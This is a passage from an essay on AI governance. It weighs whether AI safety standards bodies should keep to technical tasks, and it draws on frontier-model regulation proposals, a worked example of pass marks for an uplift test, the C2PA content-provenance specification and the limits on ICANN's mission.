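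Frontier developers are better placed to resist than domain name registrants were, because they are few and rich and would probably have seats on the body. They would fight conditions that cost them money, but have less reason to fight those that fall on their users or on smaller rivals. Control would also be incomplete. A US rule could keep a foreign model off the US market, but it could hardly stop people from downloading one whose developer had published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

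Founders could try to avoid creating a bottleneck by letting several bodies issue certificates, but developers might then pick the most lenient body. A dominant cloud company could still create a bottleneck by insisting on one body's certificate.

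## The case that AI safety standards should not be confined to technical matters

Froomkin hoped that a body with a truly technical job would have little need for a popular vote. Many writers on AI standards doubt that the job can be so technical, but they disagree about what to do about it. Some say a technical remit hides choices about values and leaves out harms the public cares about, so a standards body should cover more subjects and include more kinds of people. Others don't want a private body making such choices, whoever sits on it, and would leave them to legislatures, agencies and courts.

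### What a safety test leaves out

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the regulator should have a broader remit. They wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, shortly after Hassabis published his plan and Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. They worry that a private, industry-funded regulator, which they don't oppose in itself, would test models only for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. In their view, people would not trust a regulator whose tests covered the dangers that worry developers and the security services but left out jobs, privacy and inequality.

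Suppose a model passes every test on cyberattacks and pathogens, and an employer then uses it to rank job applicants. If the model marks down everyone over fifty, the people it rejects may learn that the national AI safety body had approved it. They would be unlikely to think better of the body because it had kept to its charter.

Nguyen and colleagues offer no survey or past case to support their forecast about trust. People board aircraft without asking whether the certifier checked airline wages, so people can trust a narrow test if everyone understands what it covers. A certificate worded "does not help build biological weapons" would probably disappoint fewer people than one worded "safe". Their point about foreign governments is harder to answer. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to accept the verdicts of an American body funded by American companies,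 and a certificate is much less useful to a developer if other countries ignore it.

They would therefore reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect a budget for assessing effects on rights, such as privacy and confidentiality. They also complain about effects on jobs and inequality, but propose no specific test for either. It is hard to see how such effects could be tested before release. A tester can check whether a model reveals personal data, but the model's effect on wages depends on who buys it and what they do with it. The article also does not say whether a model that did badly on rights could still be sold. If it couldn't, the standards body would be deciding social policy for the whole industry.

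### Who pays for the definition of "safe"

Nguyen and colleagues do not rely on a wider board to keep the body honest. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and must have more public governors than industry ones. Even so, they report concerns about "composition drift", where public members develop new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. They also cite the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

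Their remedy is to split the work three ways, with separate money for each part:

- Specification means deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for it.
- Infrastructure means the shared tools for running tests. AI companies should pay for these, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium.
- Evaluation means testing the models. Institutions with a public-interest record should do it, for example RAND, which can handle classified research, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

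Companies would also have to promise money and model access together, for several years at a time. They now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse it.

This would make it harder for a developer to buy a convenient definition of safety, but it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Money from outside the industry isn't necessarily neutral either, since governments and foundations have their own priorities. Nguyen and colleagues seem aware of this where security agencies are concerned, and there they want a scope limit as firm as any in Bayer's proposal. They would let a small group with security clearances relay intelligence about threats, but would not let the government write the tests. They also want the rules on secrecy settled before the first classified finding, because secrecy designations tend to expand when nobody defines them.

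### Seats for people outside industry

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied who is able to join JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Its *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) draws on interviews with committee experts and civil society groups. Most of the experts described barriers that few campaigners could overcome. The work takes a lot of time, the procedure is complicated and opaque, and industry voices dominate. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, more than half of the committee's members represent corporate interests.

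EU law already requires the European standards bodies to involve groups that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. But AI systems also affect asylum seekers and voters, who don't clearly belong to any of those categories. The institute suggests widening the list, paying more individual experts from civil society to take part, and funding a central hub to guide them through the standards process.

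The institute held few interviews, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public, and it calls its findings inconclusive. It recommends wider membership, but thinks more seats would bring in more points of view and probably not the legal and political guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements on fundamental rights. It therefore also suggests that the European Commission write some specifications itself, and that a public benchmarking institute take up questions the committee avoids. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says more bluntly that industry presents standard-setting as free of politics while working to keep the rules weak.

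### Deadlock and capture

Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that giving people seats on a committee will not end their disagreements about values. The best evidence for this comes from critics of private standard-setting. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes how a 52-member expert group with mixed interests spent nine months on AI ethics guidelines for the EU. The members could not agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, and the text they adopted listed "critical concerns" instead.

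ISO had a similar experience with ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. ISO's consumer policy committee, which in practice mainly reflected industry's interests, recommended a standard that auditors could use to certify companies. An advisory group with a wider membership, drawn from business, labour, environmental and consumer groups, UN bodies and developing countries, wanted guidance only. This group also told ISO to narrow the subject and avoid issues that only politics could resolve.

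The drafters then argued over the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the science is certain. They could not agree whether the duty should depend on cost. Some governments feared that lawyers might cite their experts' positions as evidence of state practice, and so as a source of international law. The experts were formally independent, but they began to follow their governments' positions. Most of the final text kept to principles that states had already accepted, and ISO says nobody may certify a company against the text.

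ISO did finish the document, so this is a case of dilution more than deadlock. Laux and colleagues cite one scholar's view that the ban on certification was partly meant to stop companies from using the standard as a facade. If so, the weak document may have done less harm than a strong-looking certificate would have. But for a body whose approval is supposed to keep dangerous models off the market, guidance that nobody can fail would be close to useless. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, points to another drawback of widening the scope of standards. Standards are useful partly because people treat them as the single best formula, and people may stop doing so once everyone admits that a committee bargained over the values in them.

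The worry about capture is mostly about money. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, runs dozens of projects at once. A large company can send someone to each, whereas a consumer group with one specialist might manage two or three. Adding subjects could therefore increase industry's influence unless someone pays for outsiders to follow them. The remedy is funding, which Nguyen and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace Institute both ask for. Narrowing the remit would leave company engineers on the committee and give outsiders less reason to attend.

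### Taking the value choices away from private bodies

The EU legislature is supposed to make the political choices and leave only technical ones to standards bodies. An EU law on boats, for example, sets the maximum noise in decibels, and engineers work out how to meet it. The 2021 draft of the AI Act instead asked for an "acceptable" level of risk to fundamental rights and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that there is no agreed scale for harm to rights, so a committee that made these words precise would be making political choices the legislature had left open.

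Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrote that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur, because companies could interpret the law for themselves but would find it cheaper and legally safer to follow an official standard. The European Parliament has no binding veto over those standards. They also saw a constitutional risk that EU courts, under a doctrine that goes back to the *Meroni* cases of 1958, might treat the arrangement as an unlawful transfer of the Commission's rule-making power to private bodies.

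A shorter list of topics would not answer this objection. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even ordinary safety standards involve choices about how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain, and Bayer's organisation would have to make such choices even though it is confined to catastrophes. More seats for civil society would not answer the objection either, because an unelected campaign group has no better right than a company to decide how much discrimination the law permits.

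Refusing to answer such questions also has consequences. Laux and colleagues call them "hard normative questions", meaning questions about which interpretation of an idea like fairness to adopt, or how to settle a trade-off between competing interests. They read several of SC 42's documents and found that the drafters had mostly avoided answering them. A technical report on bias describes ways to measure fairness but does not define it. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, sets no benchmark for data quality and requires an organisation to define its own requirements, so a company can earn a certificate after choosing the threshold itself.

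The same thing can happen when a standard is late. Haggard and McKinney (2026) report in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the EU has postponed the duties on standalone high-risk systems until December 2027 because the standards and other tools were not ready. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that in such gaps a company's internal paperwork determines what the law means in practice. It gives the example of the Dutch tax administration, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing external forced a correction. The example supports having a standard, but it also weakens the case for simply trusting public authorities, because a public authority harmed those families.

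Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standards body would specify the minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and local decision-makers with the necessary legitimacy would decide what results were good enough. For example, a court considering a system to help with bail decisions would see the system's error rates for different groups before deciding whether to use it. This gives the private body a narrow function, although the proposal starts from the complaint that narrow, technical standards hide value choices.

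The arrangement suits a court or a school choosing a system for its own use. For a frontier model, it has the same problem as Yoo's plan to let customers judge the risk, because an attacker's victims never chose the model. A national government would have to make the decision about risks to people who didn't choose the model.

### An aviation regulator for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to have the power to block dangerous AI models. In an essay that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) dates to 10 June, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which may not fly until they meet the Federal Aviation Administration's safety requirements. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing of models above a threshold of computing power, either by a government agency or by private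 organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or have it withdrawn.

Amodei's argument is mainly about danger, not about who has the right to make value choices. Anthropic had earlier supported laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Amodei thinks that changed with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. But he doesn't want a broad regulator. The power to block would cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His list is about as short as Bayer's, but he would put a government in charge of it.

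Amodei is also worried about jobs, but would address them outside the testing regime. He proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if work becomes permanently scarce, long-term income support. On this view, safety tests can leave out employment as long as Congress deals with it separately. Nguyen and colleagues would presumably answer that Congress may not do so. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want federal legislation that also includes representation from civil society, so one can prefer public law and still support wider membership.

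Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a policy framework that month. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests options that lawmakers could combine. One would make the agency go to court for any remedy. Another would let it act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Those violations would include a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

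This last safeguard weakens the case for public authority. If the agency may not judge the risk, the developer or the evaluator decides what counts as "significant", and the evaluator may well be private. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing a threshold into the statute, as they did with decibels for boats, but they would need a reliable scale. Anthropic also expects the list of risks to change over time, and an agency with the power to change that list could extend its own mandate.

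### Expertise and political direction

Amodei concedes part of the narrow-mandate side's reply when he writes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. He gives an example from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its requirements in advance, ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can revise its requirements much more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

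Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) goes further and says the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk and no institution built to act on it. But a private body would have the same trouble measuring risk. Nguyen and colleagues see "no settled science of frontier assessment" and would have any new body describe its early results as provisional. The private body's advantage is in staff, since companies now employ many of the experts. An agency could borrow that expertise by licensing outside evaluators, though it would then depend on them. The shortage extends beyond technical expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) warns that officials are also likely to know too little about the particular social groups that a system affects.

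The danger of political direction is easier to document. The Hoover Institution describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators and said it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

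A defender of private standards could cite those 18 days as a warning about how officials use such power once they have it, but the government acted without a dedicated AI agency, so declining to create one offers little protection. Anthropic's proposed safeguards would offer only a little more, because they might force a new agency to go to court but would not by themselves bind the Commerce Department.

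Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* that EU officials had joined working-group discussions on AI standards, especially over fundamental rights, and that the EU acknowledged this was exceptional. They warn that such tactics may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. The officials' presence looks like interference to someone who wants standards bodies kept technical, but someone who thinks public authorities should make value choices should probably welcome it, because the officials answer, however indirectly, to elected politicians.

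*Governing AI Without Agencies* tries to avoid the problem by having industry regulate itself, while the federal government supports this by linking its purchasing to benchmarks. Congress would not have to design an agency. But whoever runs federal purchasing would decide which benchmarks counted, and a new administration could choose different ones.

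## Can technical questions in AI safety be separated from policy questions?

Defenders of a narrow mandate think experts can settle some safety questions whatever their politics, while critics think choices about values run through the whole job. Each side could be right about a different part of the same document. A standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release has six steps:

1. Choose the harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
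2. Choose the measure, such as the share of novices who can finish a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help.
3. Run the test.
4. State the uncertainty in the result.
5. Set the pass mark.
6. Attach a consequence, such as a ban on releasing a model that fails.

### Which steps experts can settle

Running the test is the most technical step. People who disagree about regulation can still agree that testers should assign novices to groups at random, and that developers shouldn't see the questions beforehand. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, and points out that such access can spoil a benchmark even if the developer never trains on it. Standards bodies already work on test methods. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards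 For Frontier Models* (2026) mentions a project at ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee that covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and benchmarks for language models.

Stating the uncertainty is nearly as technical. A statistician can work out how far a result might be off because the testers, by chance, recruited unusually skilled novices. It is harder to judge how well a laboratory exercise represents a real attack, or how long the result will stay true. Manheim and colleagues note that a model's ability to write programs may not help a bioterrorist today but could do so as biological design tools improve. Experts will disagree about these questions of fact, but later evidence could show who was right.

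Choosing what to measure is partly a technical question and partly a policy question. A test on novices shows whether a model lets more people carry out an attack, while a test on trained biologists shows whether it makes capable people more dangerous. Experts can say which test is cheaper, safer and easier to repeat. The choice of test for a standard depends partly on who the likely attackers are and partly on which attacks people most want to prevent.

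Experts can also tell a committee which harms are plausible, but not which ones a standard should cover. For example, the EU's list of systemic risks for general-purpose models includes harmful manipulation, while the US administration told NIST to remove misinformation from its AI risk framework.

Setting the consequence of a harm depends on authority more than on knowledge. Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards and audits from regulatory oversight, which they say determines legal obligations and consequences. A US bill that MINT Research (2026) describes would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict or shut down an AI system if its unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage. An accountant can work out whether the damage reached $100 million, but accounting can't show that the limit should be $100 million rather than $50 million.

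Legislators make a similar choice when they decide which models a law covers. California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a cut-off that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow may miss dangerous ones.

### One result, three rules

The two sides disagree most about the pass mark, and an invented example shows why. Suppose testers ask novices to complete a dangerous task using harmless materials, and 5% succeed without the model and 9% with it. The 95% interval around the 9% runs from 4% to 14%, roughly what a group of 125 novices would give. Everyone on the committee accepts these numbers, but three members each propose a different rule.

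| Rule | Relevant figure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The estimated success rate with the model must stay below 10% | 9% | Pass |
| The upper bound of the interval must stay below 10% | 14% | Fail |
| The model may raise the success rate by no more than 3 percentage points | 4 points | Fail |

The first rule uses the best guess, so the public bears the risk if that guess is too low. The second requires the developer to show that the danger is small. If the success rate stayed at 9%, the testers would need more than 3,000 novices in the group with the model to bring the upper bound under 10%. This rule therefore also determines how much a developer must spend on testing. The third rule counts only what the model adds. It would pass a model that raised the rate from 0.5% to 3%, even though success would then be six times as likely.

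A fourth member might propose failing the model only if the rise is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the unaided group was the same size, the interval around the rise would run from about -2 to 10 points, so the model would pass.

More testing would not end the argument, because the members disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake and whether danger that existed without a model should count against it. Even if the committee knew that the true rates were exactly 5% and 9%, the model would still pass the first two rules and fail the third.

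Experts could do more if someone else first decided how much risk was acceptable. Suppose a legislature said that a model may cause no more than one extra successful attack per century, and intelligence agencies expected one serious attempt every four years, or 25 per century. If attackers did about as well as the novices, a rise of 4 percentage points would produce one extra success, so the model would just meet the limit. The estimate of 25 attempts might be badly wrong, but it is a factual question. The legislature would have made the value judgement, so the committee could calculate the pass mark.

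### What standards experts think they can decide

Roberts and Ziosi put a similar problem to people who write and use AI standards, in an Oxford study published in June 2025. They chose the fairness of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because the subject is contested but researchers have studied it for years. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who wrote standards at traditional bodies such as ISO, people who worked for rival groups such as industry consortia, and people who used standards in government or business. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them. One interviewee suggested that some of these people see standards as the answer to every problem.

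The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer. Existing standards define terms, describe where bias comes from and set out statistical ways to measure it. But many doubted that a standards body could decide what is fair. Members have to put their disagreements in technical terms, so someone who thinks a rule is unjust must find a technical objection to it. One interviewee said that standards bodies are used to agreeing on a measurement, but what counts as fair depends on the circumstances.

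As with the novices, two committees could also accept the same figures and reach opposite verdicts because the law differs between countries. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer interviews 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should therefore interview at least 40 of every 100 women. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal under UK equality law.

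More optimistic interviewees thought standards bodies could give technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. ISO and IEC's technical report on bias, for example, treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

Language models also make it harder to choose what to measure. A tester can count who gets an interview when software ranks job applicants, but a chatbot produces text on every subject, and experts have not agreed on what to count. So a technical body may be unable to settle even the technical part of a standard, at least for a while. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

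Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that traditional bodies write general standards on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand, rather than on the newest ones. These should especially include standards for how a company manages its risks, which auditors can certify. Faster groups, such as MLCommons and governments' AI safety institutes, should write the detailed specifications and work with the standards bodies as partners. Roberts and Ziosi also want better training and small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and another said that well-paid company experts spend 80 hours a week on standards while civil society experts struggle to find five.

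This division of labour separates slow work from fast work, not technical questions from political ones. A detailed specification is the kind of document that might set a pass mark, which requires a judgement about acceptable risk. If an industry consortium writes the specification, that judgement moves to a body where developers have more say and outsiders probably have less. A management standard leaves the pass mark to each company, as ISO/IEC 42001 does with data quality.

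The study reports interviewees' opinions, but Roberts and Ziosi do not say how many people held each one. ISO funded the study, which makes the doubts it reports about what ISO can do more convincing. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that fairness may not be representative of other subjects. Fairness is probably a harder case than biological weapons in one respect, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is, while almost everyone agrees that fewer people should be able to build a biological weapon. That agreement should make it easier to agree on the harm from biological weapons, but it would not help the committee choose among the three rules.

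### A standard that avoids judging content

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has tried to keep technical questions separate from policy questions. Its members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and it writes a specification for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program attaches this record to the file as a cryptographically signed list of statements. Anyone can then use a program called a validator to check the record for tampering.

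Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" about whether a file's history is good or bad. They should address only whether the statements about that history belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. Under the convention C2PA follows for capitalised words, "should not" allows exceptions for good reason. C2PA uses the stricter "must not" elsewhere, for example to stop its specifications from requiring anyone's identity.

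The limit covers what C2PA writes but not how others use it, and C2PA itself is mainly responsible for enforcing it. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, part of its assessment of possible harms, says the assessment should lead C2PA to lobby for laws that avoid misuse and to set up ways to make products comply with the principles.

Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from December 2025, still states the rule almost word for word. C2PA also narrowed its work in January 2024, when version 2.0 removed the standard ways to endorse a file, to identify the people who worked on it, and to say whether AI developers may train on it. But demand for these features continued. The Creator Assertions Working Group now writes specifications that let creators state their intentions about their content, and slides from C2PA (2024) list identity and AI training among the extensions to its core work. In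 the terms used for the other cases, the disputed work was displaced.

The C2PA specification has weakened a related promise. In 2022 it said creators and publishers "always have control" over which provenance data a file includes. Version 2.3 only "strongly encouraged" the makers of cameras and software to give creators and publishers that control.

C2PA also has to judge the people who sign files, though not the files themselves. A signature means little if anyone can produce one, so C2PA keeps a list of the organisations whose certificates it trusts. It used to run the list informally, but it moved the list into a formal conformance programme (C2PA, 2025) and planned to freeze the old one on 1 January 2026. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the programme now sets security levels for certificates, so that platforms can tell strong evidence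 from weak. These are mostly engineering judgements, and the operator of a validator can also use its own list. But the judgements matter more as more people expect to see a credential. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself count against a file.

### How people use the credentials

The greatest pressure on the rule comes from people who want to know whether a picture is true. Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, say that a valid record does not prove truth. Their statement carries some weight because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has no interest in understating what it can do. The Decoder reports that one of them, Eric Horvitz, has to keep telling lawmakers that the labels show only where something came from. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the research, reports that viewers can also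 mistake the labels for proof of truth.

C2PA may add to the confusion by defining authenticity in its specification as a set of facts that a computer can check for tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a more ordinary sense, which includes whether a picture truthfully represents real events. The paper says that advocates and promotional material for C2PA have sometimes overstated what C2PA delivers.

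The narrow technical verdict on whether a signature is valid can also be wrong. A photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon cancelled every certificate it had issued. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two validators that C2PA had accepted as conforming. One reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither reported the cancellation. C2PA had left the check for cancelled certificates optional to protect privacy, so even a validator setting involved a trade-off between privacy and detecting cancelled certificates.

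The choice of which facts to record isn't neutral either. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes a new statement that identifies the AI model used to make a file and the level of human oversight. Suppose a war photographer uses AI to remove the grain from a genuine picture, while a propagandist films actors with an ordinary camera. Only the genuine picture might carry an AI label. Both records would be accurate, and C2PA would have made no judgment about either work, but a hurried viewer might well trust the staged film over the genuine picture.

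Other organisations then attach consequences to C2PA records. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, partly by reading these records, according to The Linux Foundation's *C2PA Welcomes TikTok to Steering Committee* (2026). TikTok also lets users choose how much AI-generated content they see, so a label could reduce a video's audience.

Governments have added their own requirements. EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) says that large platforms in California must let users inspect provenance information starting in January 2027, and that some cameras and phones must record it starting in 2028. The law could increase demand for C2PA's specification even if C2PA doesn't change it.

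WITNESS, a human rights group that has taken part in C2PA's work, worries that others could use the credentials to expose people's identities or control what they say. Its *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) introduces a report on these risks. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells one of the report's imagined scenarios. A documentary maker uses C2PA software, which is nominally optional, because she would lose her distributors if she refused. She enters her name when she installs it, and later wants to send damaging footage to reporters anonymously.

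In WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the group and another organisation, Digital Medusa, urge the European Commission not to use C2PA to manage copyright, which it was not designed to do. Such a use would resemble what trademark owners asked of the domain name system, except that the Commission would be choosing to rely on C2PA, and C2PA would not need to enforce anything. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* concludes that a standard needs oversight both before and after publication.

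C2PA's rule has therefore held in the limited sense that its specification still includes no judgment about whether content is true or good. This is partly because C2PA can do its job without setting a threshold that content must pass, unlike a body that has to decide whether a model may be sold.

### How much a technical mandate could cover

A strictly technical mandate could cover running tests, stating the uncertainty in the results, and most of the design of a measure once someone else has named the harm. It could also cover calculating a pass mark from a risk limit set by a legislature. These tasks would probably fill most of the pages of a safety standard. But the mandate would exclude deciding which harm to measure, how much risk to accept and what happens when a model fails, and these decisions together determine whether a company may release a model.

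A body that kept to this mandate could publish the result of the hypothetical test as "5% without the model, 9% with it, interval 4% to 14%" without further comment. Hassabis's proposed body could do this while testing was voluntary. Once a model had to pass before deployment, somebody would have to decide what counts as passing, and the body could stay technical only if Congress or a regulator made that decision.

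Even if the body published only the figures, an insurer could still refuse to cover any model above 8%, but the charter could at least require the body to print the unaided rate and the interval beside every result. The charter would also need a rule about which laboratories may run the tests, because a body that approves the testers has some power over the results even if it never sets a pass mark.

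## Did ICANN's written limits bind it?

ICANN coordinates the root, the master list of the internet's directory, and the blocks of numbers computers use as addresses. Everyone with a domain name relies on the root for others to find them.

A charter can limit an AI testing body to publishing figures only if someone can enforce it. ICANN has had written limits of some kind since 1998, and governments, trademark owners and campaigners have pushed against them ever since. It is a hard test of whether such limits can be enforced, because it controls a bottleneck and its users can hardly leave.

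### A narrow task with a trademark problem attached

The earliest limit comes from the White Paper, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), in which NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, invited companies, engineers and users to form a private corporation. NTIA wanted a stable way to handle "the narrow issues of management and administration of Internet names and numbers", and it gave the corporation four functions: allocating blocks of numbers to regional registries, overseeing the servers that hold the master list, deciding when to add new endings such as .com, and coordinating the assignment of other technical parameters. When some people asked for principles on human rights and free speech, NTIA replied that it was not setting up a system of internet "governance" and that existing protections would continue to apply.

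Several commenters already suspected that names would cause more trouble than numbers. They wanted separate bodies, so that the fairly technical job of allocating numbers would not get caught up in fights over names. NTIA called the concern legitimate but kept both jobs in one body, because they had to be coordinated and a second body would cost more.

The White Paper was a statement of policy without the force of law. The Commerce Department could hold ICANN to it through the agreements the two later signed, but a domain name holder could not sue over it.

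None of the four functions mentions trademarks, but NTIA discussed them at length in the same document. It promised to ask the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, to recommend a uniform way of settling disputes over domain names. NTIA said this procedure should be limited to cybersquatting, and that two parties with legitimate claims to the same name should go to court.

The UDRP, the arbitration policy that ICANN adopted in 1999, roughly follows that boundary. A trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. If an airline and a tap maker both trade as Delta, neither can take the other's domain merely by owning a trademark.

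The limit held in the sense that ICANN stayed within an exception its founders had written. But the exception brought ICANN a little closer to content, because an arbitrator deciding whether someone is using a name in bad faith will often look at what is on the website.

### Promises about content

Until 2016, ICANN's bylaws described its mission but did not forbid it to regulate content. ICANN's *Governance Documents* set out that mission as coordinating the internet's names and numbers "at the overall level" and, above all, keeping those systems stable and secure.

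In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new domain endings, and more than 1,200 resulted (ICANN, 2026). Governments worried that some of them would mislead or harm people. The Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN's Board, asked for safeguards after a meeting in Beijing in 2013. ICANN responded with public interest commitments, which are clauses in its contracts with registries, the companies that run the endings.

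Some of these clauses apply to every registry. ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* for the latest round reproduces one that reaches website owners through a chain of contracts. Registries must require registrars to prohibit malware, phishing, piracy, counterfeiting and copyright infringement, among other things, in their customer agreements, and to provide for consequences that include suspending the domain name. Others apply only to sensitive endings. A registry whose ending might encourage harassment, such as .gripe or .wtf, must publish policies to minimise cyberbullying.

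Registries could also volunteer their own commitments. For example, .sucks agreed to ban cyberbullying and .music agreed to ban piracy (Murphy, 2024, *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead*).

ICANN had not started inspecting websites, but a registry that ignored bullying or piracy could now be in breach of its contract with ICANN. ICANN had gone beyond its narrow task of 1998 by taking on responsibility for promises about content, without amending its mission. The negotiators had little reason to resist, because governments got safeguards, applicants got their domain endings, and ICANN could satisfy both by adding a clause. The restrictions fell mostly on future customers, who had no part in the negotiation because they had not yet registered a name.

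### The 2016 bylaws

In 2016 the US government was preparing to give up its remaining contract with ICANN, which gave it the power to hold ICANN to its task. ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which represents civil society and other noncommercial users, has since described limits on ICANN's mission as a critical part of the reforms required before the contract ended. The bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted on 27 May contained an explicit prohibition.

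Section 1.1 is still in force in the version amended in June 2022, ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022). Its main provisions are these:

- Under paragraph (a), the mission is "to ensure the stable and secure operation of the Internet's unique identifier systems". Policies on names must concern matters "for which uniform or coordinated resolution is reasonably necessary" to keep the directory open, compatible, resilient, secure or stable.
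- Under paragraph (b), ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission".
- Under paragraph (c), ICANN "shall not regulate" two things, and the drafters defined "regulate" as to "impose rules and restrictions on". One is "services that use the Internet's unique identifiers". The other is "the content that such services carry or provide". Both bans apply "outside the express scope of Section 1.1(a)".

The last phrase could mean that ICANN may regulate content when this helps to keep the directory secure, or it could simply restate that the mission is narrow. The draft that ICANN circulated in April 2016 was aimed at the terms ICANN imposes through its contracts with registries and registrars, whereas the final text prohibits regulation more generally.

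Paragraph (d) contains the exemptions. Nobody may challenge a registry or registrar contract "in force on 1 October 2016" on the ground that its terms exceed ICANN's mission. This also covers renewals, and later contracts to the extent that their terms "do not vary materially" from the standard form of that date. A party to one of these contracts can still object on other grounds, such as how ICANN interprets a clause. Another exemption protects policies that take account of domain names as words in a natural language, presumably including the UDRP. ICANN may also enforce agreements, "including public interest commitments", but only in service of its mission.

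The members had therefore given ICANN its first clear ban on regulating content, but exempted the existing content commitments from it. A .sucks customer who thinks that cyberbullying is outside ICANN's remit can't make that argument in any of ICANN's own proceedings. The members probably had to exempt these commitments to reach agreement, since registries had signed the contracts containing them and governments had relied on them.

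### What a complainant can win

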